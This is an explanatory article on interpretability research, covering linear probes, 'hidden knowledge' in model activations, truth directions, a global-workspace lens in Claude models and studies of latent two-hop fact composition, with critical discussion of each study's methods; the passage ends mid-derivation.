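A model's activations can contain information that its answer does not reflect. A probe trained on those activations sometimes gets a question right that the model gets wrong. Because the model may never use the information the probe reads, researchers should be careful about concluding, as they often do, that the model knows more than its answers show.

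### Training and testing a probe

The probe for sugar-free drinks described earlier was a linear probe: it computes $p = \sigma(w \cdot h_\ell + b)$ from the activations $h_\ell$ at one layer $\ell$. Training such a probe means finding the $w$ and $b$ that minimise

$$-\sum_i \big[\,y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\,\big] + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

Here $y_i$ is the label of text $i$ (1 if it has the property, 0 if not), and $p_i$ is the probe's estimate for that text. The sum is large when the probe gives the correct labels low probabilities. The last term keeps the probe's weights small, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly. Training the probe does not change the language model.

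A probe has to be tested on texts it wasn't trained on, because it can do well on its training texts without having found a real pattern. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model from Alibaba, has 3,584 activations per token at each layer. A probe with one weight for each activation, trained on only 400 texts, can almost always reproduce any set of labels, even random ones. Researchers therefore often split the texts into five parts, train on four, test on the fifth, and repeat until every part has been used for testing.

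### Correct answers that a model almost never gives

Most tests of factual knowledge look at a single answer. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, looked instead at how a model ranks many possible answers to the same question. They paired every correct answer $a$ with every plausible wrong answer $\tilde a$ and computed the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher:

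$$K_q = \frac{1}{|\Omega|} \sum_{(a,\tilde a) \in \Omega} \mathbb{1}\big[S(q,a) > S(q,\tilde a)\big]$$

$\Omega$ is the set of pairs for the question $q$, and $S$ is any method that uses the model to score an answer. The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. If $K_q$ is 1, every correct answer outranks every wrong one.

With this definition, the researchers could compare external scores, which use only the model's output probabilities, with internal scores, which use its activations. They tried three external scores: the probability that the model produces the answer, that probability adjusted for the answer's length, and the probability that the model labels the answer correct when asked to check it. Their internal score came from a linear probe, which read the activations after the model had processed the question and a candidate answer. If the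 probe's scores give a higher average $K$ than every external score, the researchers say the model has "hidden knowledge".

One of their questions asks which company produces the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, gave these scores:

| Candidate answer | Correct? | Probability of producing it | Probability of labelling it correct | Probe |
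|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs in the right order | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

The probe ranks the answers perfectly, but it gives each of the two correct answers a probability below 0.5 of being right. A perfect $K$ therefore shows only that the ranking is correct, which isn't enough to say that the activations mark "Volvo" as true.

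The full study tested three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. The probe beat the best external score in all 12 combinations of model and question type, by 40% on average. The margin was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Meta's Llama 3 8B.

The best external score always came from the checking prompt, so models could often verify an answer that they were unlikely to produce. A user can see this gap without access to the model's internals. Both the checking prompt and the probe supply the answer, so in the terms used here they test recognition, and "hidden knowledge" is recognition that is missing from the model's own judgment of the answer. Part of the 40% may also come from the probe's training on 2,000 questions with labelled answers, since the checking prompt had no training. A classifier trained on the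 external scores with the same labels would be a fairer comparison.

The researchers also sampled 1,000 answers to each question from the model. For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 were wrong. When the researchers added the correct answer by hand, the probe ranked it above every wrong answer in 9% of all questions. The figure was 7.2% under a stricter test, which also required the model to give the correct answer a probability below 1%. Gekhman and colleagues describe these as answers that a model knows perfectly but practically never generates.

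The wording of the answers may also explain the result. The correct examples used to train the probe matched names in the question database exactly, while the wrong ones were generated by the model with randomness set high, which tends to produce sloppier text. The probe could have learned to prefer names that look like database entries, which would favor the answers added by hand, since they all came from the database. To measure this effect, one could add a wrong name from the same database to each list and count how often the probe ranks it first.

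Using the probe to choose among the 1,000 sampled answers raised accuracy only slightly, from the 21.2% the models achieved by always taking the most probable next token to 23.7%. Accuracy would have been 32% if the sampled answers had always included the correct one.

### Unanswerable questions and medical emergencies

Llama 3.1 8B, another open model from Meta, shows a much wider gap on questions that have no answer. Of the 3,369 questions in the SelfAware collection, about 2,340 come from existing question-answering benchmarks and have answers. The rest are unanswerable because they are subjective, hypothetical, contradictory or about the future. A probe on the activations at layer 15, about halfway through the network, separated the two groups with a balanced accuracy of 97.4%. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on the two groups, so guessing scores 50% even if one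 group is larger.) Yet the model declined to answer only 24.4% of the unanswerable questions.

The model also declined to answer 641 of the 2,337 answerable questions for which counts exist, or 27.4%. Its refusals were therefore almost unrelated to the property that the probe measures. On average, the unanswerable questions that the model answered were slightly closer to the unanswerable end of the scale than the ones it declined.

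The choice of questions weakens this apparent evidence of knowledge that has no effect on behaviour. The unanswerable questions came from a different source than the answerable ones, so the probe may have partly learned to recognise the style of trivia questions. Refusal is also an imperfect measure of whether the model behaved well, because a thoughtful reply to a question about the meaning of life is not a failure, and declining an obscure trivia question can be the right choice. A small language model classified which replies were refusals, and a person checked only 15 of its classifications.

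Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, found a gap between models' internal information and their answers in medicine, where mistakes are more serious. They gave models 400 short medical cases and asked whether each contained a hazard that required action. A physician wrote 200 of the cases, and the other 200 were real messages from patients in Medicaid, the US health programme for people on low incomes. Three physicians labelled the cases and found 144 hazards. Qwen 2.5 7B flagged 65 of them, or 45.1%. A probe on its activations reached an AUROC of 98.2%, which means it would score a randomly chosen hazardous case above a randomly chosen harmless one 98.2% of the time.

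Basu and colleagues subtract one percentage from the other and report a gap of 53 points between what the model knows and what it does, but the two percentages measure different things. On accuracy, which can be compared directly, the probe classified about 96% of the cases correctly and the model about 70%, a gap of 26 points.

Some of the remaining gap comes from how the researchers scored the model's replies. They searched for phrases such as "call your doctor". But the prompt had told the model that a care coordinator was passing on the message, so it often wrote that someone should contact the patient's provider, which their search missed. With a better list of phrases, 105 of the 144 hazards counted as flagged, including half of those originally counted as missed.

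The probe's result may be inflated too. Of the 144 hazards, 132 were among the physician's cases, while most of the harmless cases were real messages. A classifier that ignored the medical content and labeled a case hazardous whenever the physician had written it would reach an AUROC of about 83%. It would be right 80% of the time, more often than Qwen by the original count. The probe must have picked up more than this to reach 98.2%, but it already scored 96% at the earliest layer, where the activations reflect little more than the words in the text. Testing it on the physician's 200 cases alone would show how much its score depends on differences between the physician's cases and the real messages.

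### Readable information and used information

These problems reflect a more general objection, which is that a probe shows that information can be read from the activations, not that the model uses it. When a model processes a message about a child who has swallowed pills, the words of the message affect its activations. Given enough labelled cases, a probe could learn from traces of such words which messages doctors consider urgent. The probe would then be classifying the messages by urgency itself, and the model might never have done so.

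John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They assigned an arbitrary label to each word and trained probes to predict both these labels and real ones, such as whether a word is a noun. If a probe does nearly as well on the arbitrary labels, it can learn almost anything, and its success on the real ones is weak evidence about the network. A large difference makes it more credible that the network has organised the information in an easily readable form, though the network may still not use it. For the medical cases, a useful similar control would be a classifier trained only on the word counts of each message. If it matched the probe, the probe's success would not be evidence that the model had worked out the hazard.

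Showing use requires an intervention. In steering, researchers add a multiple of some direction $v$ to the activations while the model runs:

$$h_\ell \leftarrow h_\ell + \alpha v$$

If adding a direction to a model's activations changes its answers as predicted, and adding a random direction of the same length does not, then the chosen direction can influence the answer. Basu and colleagues steered Qwen along the average difference between hazards it had flagged and hazards it had missed. At a strength of $\alpha = 1$, steering corrected 5 of the 79 misses and turned 5 correct detections into misses, which was no better than a random direction. At $\alpha = 10$, it corrected 19 misses and caused 4 new ones. They ran out of computing time for the random comparison at that strength, but at $\alpha = 5$ the random direction did more harm than good, while the chosen direction helped.

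They conclude that reading information from a model does not give a reliable way to correct it. The result supports this for the methods they tried, but it is weaker evidence about whether Qwen uses its information about hazards. The direction they added separates flagged hazards from missed ones, and it only partly overlaps with the direction that separates hazards from harmless cases. Half of the misses came from the list of phrases, so the added direction may also partly reflect how the model words its advice. The count covers only the hazards, so a change that made the model warn about every patient would look like a success.

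Basu and colleagues' other attempts show that a failed intervention is hard to interpret. They used a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to break Qwen's activations into thousands of simpler features, 3,695 of which were statistically associated with hazards. Fixing the 20 strongest at levels typical of flagged hazards changed none of the outcomes. They suggest that later layers compensated. But fixing random features had no effect either, so the intervention may have been too weak to test anything.

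Successful steering has the opposite weakness, because a strong enough change to the activations may produce behaviour that the information would never cause at its normal strength. Activation patching reduces this problem by copying activations from a real run of the same model. But the copied activations contain many kinds of information, so the most specific test is to exchange only the part that a probe reads.

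### Whether truth directions behave like beliefs

The probes described so far each look for one narrow property. Some researchers have looked for a direction that separates true statements from false ones on any subject, which would come closer to a belief. Collin Burns and colleagues did so without any labels in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). They gave a model each question twice, once with the answer "yes" ($x^+$) and once with "no" ($x^-$), and trained a probe to minimise

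$$\big[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\big]^2 + \min\big[p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\big]^2$$

The first term penalizes the probe when the two probabilities don't add up to one, and the second keeps it from assigning 50% to everything. The probe's answers were on average about four points more accurate than the models' own. In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark used labelled statements on simple matters, such as which country a city is in, to find directions in a model's activations that separate true statements from false ones. A direction found on one topic often worked on others, and adding it to the activations could make a model treat a false statement as true.

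Accuracy is not enough for belief, because beliefs also have to fit together. If $p$ measures how strongly a model believes something, it should roughly satisfy

$$p(\text{not } A) = 1 - p(A), \qquad p(A \text{ and } B) \le \min\big[p(A),\, p(B)\big]$$

A probe is not measuring belief if it gives a high probability to both "Tequila comes from agave" and "Tequila does not come from agave."

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann showed that early probes which did well on ordinary statements did badly on the negated versions. They also pointed out that the formula of Burns and colleagues does not single out truth, because any property that only one of the two versions has, such as being what most people would say, also satisfies it.

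In *Truth is Universal* (2024), Lennart Bürger and colleagues largely explained why probes trained to tell true statements from false ones can fail on negated statements. They found two directions in the model's activations. One separates true from false whether or not the statement contains a "not", while the other also separates them but reverses when a "not" appears. A probe trained only on positive statements learns a mixture of both, and the second direction misleads it on negations. Training on both kinds of statement largely avoids this.

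By 2025, results varied with the model and the test material. Yuntai Bao and colleagues reported in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* that some models have no consistent truth direction, and that the direction is clearer in more capable models, especially under negation. In models that had one, probes trained on simple statements also worked on logically transformed statements and on question answering. But Giovanni Servedio and colleagues found in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* that probes generalized poorly to more realistic statements that a language model had generated.

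High accuracy on negations and conjunctions is weaker evidence of coherence than it seems. Suppose a probe correctly classifies 90% of a set of statements and 90% of their negations. If it never misclassifies both a statement and its negation, it contradicts itself on 20% of the pairs. The informative cases are those where the model is wrong, because a model that believed a falsehood should also reject its negation. If a test measures only accuracy, this pattern counts as two errors rather than as a sign of belief. Gekhman and colleagues add that a probe could classify single statements by detecting the model's uncertainty, which is one reason they compare different answers to the same question.

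### A workspace of words the model could say

A language model may also contain information that only some of its internal processes can use. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for such a division in Anthropic's Claude models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5. The idea of a global workspace comes from neuroscience. According to this theory, most brain processes run separately, and information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a shared workspace that many of them can read. The researchers ask whether part of a model's activations plays a similar role, and they take no position on whether models have experiences.

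Their instrument, the Jacobian lens, needs no labels. It measures how a small change in the activations at layer $\ell$ would affect the final layer, at the same token or any later one, averaged over a thousand texts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

Combining $J_\ell$ with the step that turns the last layer into word probabilities gives a direction for every token in the vocabulary. Activity along the direction for "spider" makes the model more disposed to say "spider", now or later. Only about 25 of these directions are clearly active at a given moment. The "J-space" is the set of activations that a small number of these directions can express, and it accounts for less than 10% of the variation in the model's activations.

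One experiment found that most of what a probe could read about an entity had little effect on a model's answer by itself. The researchers used 90 two-hop questions, such as how many legs the animal that spins webs has. For each bridge entity, here the spider, they computed a direction from the average activations on texts that imply it, much as one would build a simple probe. They split this direction into the part inside the J-space and the rest, then swapped one part at a time for that of another entity, such as the ant. Swapping the J-space part changed the answer to match the new entity in 61% of cases. Swapping the rest, which carried most of the variation, did so in only 28% of cases, and in only 6% when the researchers prevented the entity from re-entering the J-space.

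Another experiment used passages that never name the language they are written in. For a Spanish passage, the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. The model then answered "French" when asked for the language, and Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish, and it still detected when a French sentence had been inserted. The network evidently also represented the language in a second form, which it used for writing and which the replacement did not change.

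Line length showed an even clearer separation between using information and reporting it. When the model continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke its own lines at about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the J-space. When a question asked for the length of a line, numbers did appear. Replacing counts in the forties with counts in the sixties then changed the answer from 46 to 65 but did not affect where the model broke its lines. Across 11 such passages, the count was present in the model in both situations, but the model could report it or reason with it only through the J-space.

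Suppressing the most active J-space directions left Sonnet 4.5 about as good as before at judging sentiment and answering multiple-choice questions, but the strongest suppression reduced its accuracy on two-hop questions to near zero.

The evidence supports a real difference between information that many processes can use and information that serves a narrower purpose, but it does not show that the two are completely separate. The model could bring the line length into the J-space as soon as a question required it, so the count was unavailable only in the sense that nothing had needed it yet. Part of the result also follows from the method, since the lens selects directions by their effect on what the model says. The more surprising finding is that these directions also play a role in unspoken reasoning.

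The lens can also miss concepts that are present, because it has directions only for single tokens and some concepts have no one-token name. In a test that exchanged countries, months, animals and numbers across 16 kinds of question, only 76 of 192 exchanges produced the matching answer, and exchanges of numbers did especially badly. Gurnee and colleagues say they cannot predict which tasks will need the J-space, so calling a task "automatic" because it doesn't need the J-space does not yet explain why it doesn't.

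A workspace might explain hidden knowledge, because the network could register that "Volvo Buses" fits the question without that information reaching the part that determines its answers. These experiments don't establish this, because they mostly tracked information that the models could already report or use. The question about the B58 would be a good test. If "Volvo" is active in the J-space while the model answers "BMW", the right answer was available but the model gave another. If "Volvo" is absent from the J-space but a probe can still identify it as correct once someone supplies it, the model can recognise the answer but has not recalled it.

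## Combining two known facts without written steps

A model that can recall two facts separately may still miss a question that needs both. Ofir Press and colleagues measured this in *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models* (2022). They asked models questions about celebrities, such as who won the Masters golf tournament in the year a certain singer was born. They also asked for each fact separately, and calculated how often a model missed the combined question when it knew both facts.

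If a model knows both facts needed for each of 120 questions but answers only 72 of the questions correctly, the gap is 1 − 72/120, or 40%. Press and colleagues found a gap of about that size in OpenAI's GPT-3 models. It did not shrink as the models grew, even though the larger models knew more single facts.

Some of this gap has causes other than a failure to combine facts. A model that gives each single fact correctly 90% of the time would have both facts available only 81% of the time (0.9²), which would produce a gap of 19% even if it combined facts perfectly. Experiments by Elhelo and colleagues also suggest that a model may retrieve a fact differently when that fact is one step of a longer question. Researchers therefore check whether the bridge entity appears inside the network and whether the answer depends on it.

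### From Dallas to Texas to Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, completes "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", without writing anything in between. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how it does this. They trained a substitute for the model's feed-forward networks that breaks the activations into simpler features, much as a sparse autoencoder does. Many of these features respond to something a person can name, such as Texas. The researchers then calculated how much each active feature contributed to features in later layers and to the answer. This gave them a map of the computation:

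1. The word "Dallas" activates features for Dallas, which activate features for Texas.
2. The word "capital" activates features that make the model more likely to name a capital, whichever one it may be.
3. The Texas features and the capital features together activate features that make "Austin" more likely.

The map describes the substitute model, so it could be wrong about the original. To check it, the researchers swapped the bridge entity in the original model. They suppressed the Texas features and switched on California features recorded on a matching sentence about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento", even though the sentence still contained "Dallas". This is hard to explain if the model had only memorised "Austin" as a response to "Dallas".

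The map also contained a direct connection from Dallas to Austin that bypassed Texas. The model apparently used this connection while also combining the two facts.

Lindsey and colleagues closely examined an easy question that the model got right. Their result shows that the mechanism exists in a commercial model. They reported that their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so the result doesn't establish how often models combine facts in this way.

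### When the bridge entity comes too late

A network's layers run in a fixed order, so to answer the question about Dallas, the network has to identify Texas before the layers that connect Texas to Austin. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) examined whether models fail such questions because they identify the intermediate answer too late.

They used Wikidata, a public database of facts, to build 82,020 two-hop questions written as incomplete sentences, such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". Here the bridge entity is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. They tested six open models with about 7 to 70 billion weights. For each model, they collected some questions it answered correctly and some it got wrong despite knowing both facts.

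To find out when the bridge entity (here, John Lennon) appeared, the researchers copied the activations at the end of "the performer of Imagine" into an unrelated prompt. This prompt was a list of names with short descriptions, and the copied activations replaced the last name. If the model then described John Lennon, the activations must have contained him. This technique, called Patchscopes, found the bridge entity in 41 to 78% of cases, mostly in early layers. The final answer appeared later, at the last word of the original sentence. In Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, the bridge entity first appeared at layer 8.9 on average when the model answered correctly and at layer 11.9 when it did not.

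Biran and colleagues infer that the network sometimes retrieves the first fact too late to use it in retrieving the second. If "John Lennon" becomes available only after the layers that could connect him to Yoko Ono, the network can't go back to those layers.

Researchers saved the activations at one word from a later layer, ran the same sentence again, and inserted the saved activations at an earlier layer. This "back-patching" produced the correct answer for 32 to 66% of the questions the model had previously gotten wrong, depending on the model and the word. Because back-patching added no new information, the network must have already contained what it needed in at least some of these cases.

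These percentages come from a lenient test, though, because a failure counted as repaired if any pair of layers produced the correct answer. A model with 32 layers has 496 possible pairs, and if each had an independent 0.1% chance of producing the answer by accident, 39% of failures would count as repaired. The pairs are far from independent, so the share repaired by chance is probably much lower. Repeating the experiment with activations from unrelated sentences would give an estimate of that share. The evidence on timing is also mixed, since in two of the six models the bridge entity appeared slightly earlier in the failures than in the successes.

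### Answers that appear before the bridge entity

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, found cases in which the order is reversed and the final answer becomes readable before a bridge entity. They applied Patchscopes to questions with two, three or four hops in Llama 3 8B and in GPT-J, an open model from 2021. On the four-hop questions that Llama 3 answered correctly, the final answer was readable at the last word of the question from layer 4.2 on average, and the first bridge entity only from layer 5.6.

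This order doesn't fit a strict chain of lookups, because at any layer a word can draw only on what it and earlier words contained in the layers below. An answer present at layer 4 can't come from a bridge entity that forms at layer 6, unless that entity was present earlier in a form that Patchscopes can't read.

Liu and colleagues propose that the early layers recall many things that the words of the question suggest, possibly including the answer, and that attention in later layers picks out the answer. Back-patching would then work because it strengthens the early recall of the answer. Biran and colleagues' results fit this explanation about as well as they fit the explanation that the model identifies the bridge entity in too late a layer.

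When Liu and colleagues counted individual questions in which both the bridge entity and the answer could be read, the answer came first in 37% of the two-hop questions, 46% of the three-hop questions and 70% of the four-hop questions. They write that they see no such inversion in two-hop questions, but that is true only of their averages, which in Llama 3 put the bridge entity at layer 4.6 and the answer at layer 10.1.

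Some of these cases are probably noise. Activations from early layers often make the model generate random text, which may happen to name a common answer such as a well-known country. A measure that records the earliest appearance counts every such chance match. When the researchers strictly filtered out random text, the four-hop averages for Llama 3 moved closer together, to layer 5.8 for the answer and 5.9 for the first bridge entity with one filter, and 5.1 and 5.9 with another. In GPT-J, the answer appeared later than the first bridge entity on average in four-hop questions even without a filter (layer 9.5 versus 5.4).

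The early answers also seem to matter more in weaker models. Corrupting the early activations at the last few words of the question reduced GPT-J's confidence in its answer more than corrupting those at the subject did. Llama 3 depended much more on the subject.

The better model, at least, still seems to answer two-hop questions usually by chaining facts through the bridge entity. But a model can also answer correctly without combining facts if words in the question suggest the answer directly, as "Dallas" suggests "Austin".

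### How shortcuts inflate the scores

Direct associations like this make it hard to measure whether a model combines facts. For example, a model might be asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. It should recall that she was born in 1984 and that the United States hosted the Games that year. But Johansson is American, and many web pages mention her and the United States together, so the model could answer correctly without using the year. The United States is also a good guess for any question about a country.

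In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024) built a test that blocks both kinds of shortcut. They searched about 4.8 billion documents from public training collections and kept only the 7,232 questions whose subject and answer never appeared in the same document. They then gave each model the questions with the specific subject removed ("In the year the person was born, ...") and, for that model, dropped any question it could still answer correctly. They also dropped answers in which the model had written out the bridge entity.

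In the example of 120 questions, suppose the model could have guessed 42 of its 72 correct answers without the subject. Such a filter would remove those 42, leaving 78 questions, of which the model answered 30 correctly. The gap would rise from 40% to about 62%.

Yang and colleagues tested 41 models, the best of which were from 2024. They report the share of questions each model answered correctly, counting only questions for which it knew both facts. The compositionality gap is 100% minus that share.

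| Bridge entity | Questions in the collection | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 166 | 82.6% | 84.5% |
| Year | 6,975 | 6.7% | 5.7% |
| All types, including cities and universities | 7,232 | 8.4% | 7.6% |

GPT-4o therefore has a gap of about 15% when the bridge entity is a country and 94% when it is a year. The overall figure of 7.6% is a poor measure of the model's general ability, because 96% of the questions in the collection use a year as the bridge entity. The same model would have scored much higher on a collection with mostly countries. The country figures are also based on at most 166 questions, and fewer after the researchers dropped those that a model could guess or whose single facts it didn't know.

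Nobody has a tested explanation for the difference. Yang and colleagues speculate that models encounter facts about countries together, or already combined, more often during training. Using Patchscopes on Mistral 7B, a small open model, they found the bridge entity more often in country questions than in year questions, which suggests that the difficulty with year questions starts at the first step. Missing facts can't be the cause, because the scores cover only questions for which a model knew both facts. When GPT-4o could write out its reasoning, it answered 92.8% of such questions correctly.

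To measure how much shortcuts matter, the researchers built a second collection with almost the same mix of question types but no filtering. Averaged over the models, scores were about three times lower on the filtered questions than on the unfiltered ones. The researchers also checked the celebrity questions of Press and colleagues against one large training collection. For 85% of the questions, the subject and the answer appeared together in at least one document. One shared document among billions doesn't mean that a model learned a shortcut, so 85% is the share of questions for which a shortcut was possible, rather than the share of answers that depended on one.

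The filtering can't be perfect either, because companies don't publish their training data. The developers of OLMo 7B do publish theirs, so Yang and colleagues could check every training sequence in order. They found 110 questions for which the model knew both facts at some point in training and didn't seem to be guessing. It answered 13 of these correctly at some point, and in 12 of the 13 it learned the single facts before the combination. The subject and the answer had never occurred in the same sequence. Even a small model therefore occasionally combines facts without having been trained on the combination.

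### How invented facts deflate them

Researchers can rule out shortcuts by inventing the facts. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) taught existing models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, about fictional people. For example, a model saw 30 wordings of the fact that Russ is married to Hay, and 30 of the fact that Hay was born in a city called Showing. The training also included the facts about hundreds of similar trios of person, spouse and city, along with the two-hop question and its answer, to teach the models the task. The researchers then asked which city Russ's spouse was born in.

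The models recalled the single facts, but without written reasoning they did no better than chance on the two-hop questions. For two of the models, the researchers could also measure the probability the model assigned to the correct answer. It was hardly higher than the probability assigned to an answer picked at random from the other questions.

That result doesn't prove that language models can't combine facts internally, because it changed when only one of the facts was invented. For example, the researchers taught Llama 3 that a fictional person's favourite programming language was Scala, then asked who created that person's favourite language. During its original training, the model had already learned who created Scala. Over 17 sets of such facts, it answered about 20% of the two-hop questions correctly. It knew over 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones, so it combined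 roughly 31% of the pairs for which it knew both facts. It failed to combine the other 69%, but no shortcut can account for its successes.

Models also did better than chance when both invented facts appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. If the facts share a document, however, training may simply link Russ to Showing. When the facts are in the prompt, the model doesn't have to recall them from its weights.

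Balesni and colleagues also tried to fix the failure to combine two invented facts. If the only problem were that the facts sit in the wrong layers, chance should put them in the right order about half the time, and accuracy should be around 50%. They still tried forcing the right order in Llama 3 8B by training only layers 0 to 12 on the marriages and only layers 12 to 24 on the birthplaces. Accuracy did not improve, which is evidence against the idea that the model fails only because it identifies the bridge entity too late.

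Balesni and colleagues suggest that the failure comes from the form in which the network represents the bridge entity. Learning that Russ is married to Hay trains the network to produce "Hay" as an output. Learning that Hay was born in Showing trains it to respond to "Hay" as an input. A two-hop question requires the network to use its own unfinished output as if it were input, and training on single facts doesn't teach it to do that. When a model writes its reasoning down, the word "Hay" enters the text and the problem disappears. This doesn't by itself explain why one real fact is enough to make a difference, which Balesni and colleagues leave to future work.

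### Why the upper layers only pass answers on

A possible reason is practice. The model's original training text may have mentioned the creator of Scala many times in sentences that describe the language without naming it, but it never mentioned Hay's birthplace in that way. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a relevant experiment in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, although they didn't design it to explain the results for invented facts.

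The researchers trained an eight-layer network from scratch on a made-up world with 2,000 entities and 200 relations. Each entity had 20 facts, for a total of 40,000. The training data included every fact on its own, as well as 273,600 two-hop questions with their answers. These questions used only 38,000 of the facts, called "practised" here. The other 2,000 did not appear in any two-hop question during training. The researchers then tested the network on new two-hop questions with every combination of practised and unpractised facts. The table gives the results for this network and for a looped network, which runs the same four layers twice instead of having eight different ones.

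| First fact | Second fact | Standard network | Looped network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practised | Practised | Perfect | 100% |
| Unpractised | Practised | Improves late in training | 97% |
| Practised | Unpractised | Near chance | 97% |
| Unpractised | Unpractised | Near chance | 84% |

In the standard network, success depends on the second fact. Balesni and colleagues found that models sometimes succeed when an invented first fact is followed by a real one, but fail when the second fact is invented. The two results match if we assume that real facts are practised.

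Zhang and colleagues first tested whether the network represents a bridge entity the same way whichever fact leads to it. They replaced the activations for the bridge entity in a two-hop question with activations for the same entity from a different fact, then checked whether the answer stayed the same. Early in training, the answer usually changed. Later it stayed the same, first with replacements from practised facts and then with replacements from unpractised ones. As each kind of replacement began to work, accuracy on questions with a practised second fact also improved. So by the end of training, the first step worked well even for unpractised facts.

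The second step fails because training on single facts does not teach the upper layers to look those facts up. When the network reads an entity and a relation, its lower layers can find the answer, and the upper layers only have to turn it into an output. In a two-hop question, the lower layers find the bridge entity, so the upper layers have to look up the second fact. They have learned to do this only for facts that occurred as second steps in the training questions. The network stores other facts only in its lower layers, so it cannot use them in the second step.

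To test this, the researchers tried to predict the final layer's activations from those at layer 5 with a single matrix:

$$h^{\text{final}} \approx W h^{5}$$

The prediction was almost perfect for single facts. One fixed matrix can translate an answer into another form, but it can't look up thousands of unrelated facts, so the lookup must have happened before layer 5. The prediction was much worse for two-hop questions, as expected if the upper layers still had to do part of the computation.

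That evidence is indirect. A stronger test was to train the upper layers further on the unpractised facts, supplied as activations instead of words. This training included no two-hop questions, yet accuracy rose substantially on those the network had previously failed. The network had evidently lacked practice in using those facts in its upper layers.

Looping removes the need for such practice because the same layers look up both facts. It also forces the network to keep the bridge entity in a form that its lowest layers can use. Zhang and colleagues compared the activations for a bridge entity at layer 5 with those for the same entity at layer 1, where it is a word in the text. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and about 0 for unrelated ones, was −0.003 in the standard network and 0.81 in the looped one.

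The looped networks scored lower on ordinary-language sentences about facts from Wikidata. The one with the same design as the network in the table scored 79% when only the second fact was unpractised and 66% when both were. Both scores are still large improvements on near-chance accuracy, but the networks were small and trained only for this task.

### How ordinary training can undo the ability

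Looping does not always help. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, trained a plain looped network on a similar made-up world and asked it two-hop questions about entities that had never served as bridges in training. It got at most 1.2% of them right. The difference is most likely due to the amount of practice. Zhang and colleagues used 7.2 two-hop questions for every practised fact, while Zhang and Chen used two, and doubling that to four didn't help. Other researchers who succeeded with looped networks also used many more two-hop examples.

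Zhang and Chen then built their own looped networks, called Baton. Between the two passes, a Baton network converts its prediction of the bridge entity into the numbers that would represent that entity as a word in the text, and feeds them into the second pass. This is close to writing the word down, but the word never appears in the text. One version, Baton-Q₀, learned to answer 99% of the questions and kept doing so until training ended.

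When the researchers passed on the raw activations instead of the converted ones, accuracy on these questions stayed at 2 to 3%, even though the network still identified the correct bridge entity at least 99.9% of the time. The network's failure to use an entity it had correctly identified is good evidence for Balesni and colleagues' suspicion that the form of the bridge entity matters.

These results came from training the network to predict only the answer to each question, whereas real language models learn to predict every word. When Zhang and Chen trained Baton-Q₀ to predict every word, its accuracy peaked at 78% on average over six runs and then fell to 49%. Final accuracy in individual runs ranged from 14 to 86%.

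The network became worse at using the bridge entity to look up the second fact. It still answered every question about a single fact correctly, and in nearly all runs it still found the right bridge entity for 86 to 100% of the two-hop questions. Supplying the correct bridge entity by hand raised accuracy by at most 18 points.

To find the cause, Zhang and Chen divided the training signal into parts. In a sentence such as "the mother of Ann's birthplace is Rome", several words are impossible to predict with certainty. After "the mother of Ann's", the text could continue with "birthplace", "employer" or any other relation. For each such word, training adjusts the network according to the difference between its predicted probabilities $q$ and the word $y$ that actually came next:

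$$q - e_y = (q - p_{\text{ref}}) + (p_{\text{ref}} - p_{\text{train}}) + (p_{\text{train}} - e_y)$$

Here $e_y$ is 1 for the word that came next and 0 for every other word, $p_{\text{train}}$ is the frequencies in the training text, and $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the probabilities from a predictor that knows the facts but treats all entities alike. Suppose Ann's mother has ten relations, but by chance the training text continues this phrase with only four of them. Then $p_{\text{ref}}$ gives all ten equal probability, while $p_{\text{train}}$ gives higher probabilities to the four. The middle bracket therefore pushes the network to memorise chance patterns in the training text. The last bracket is the noise from seeing one example at a time.

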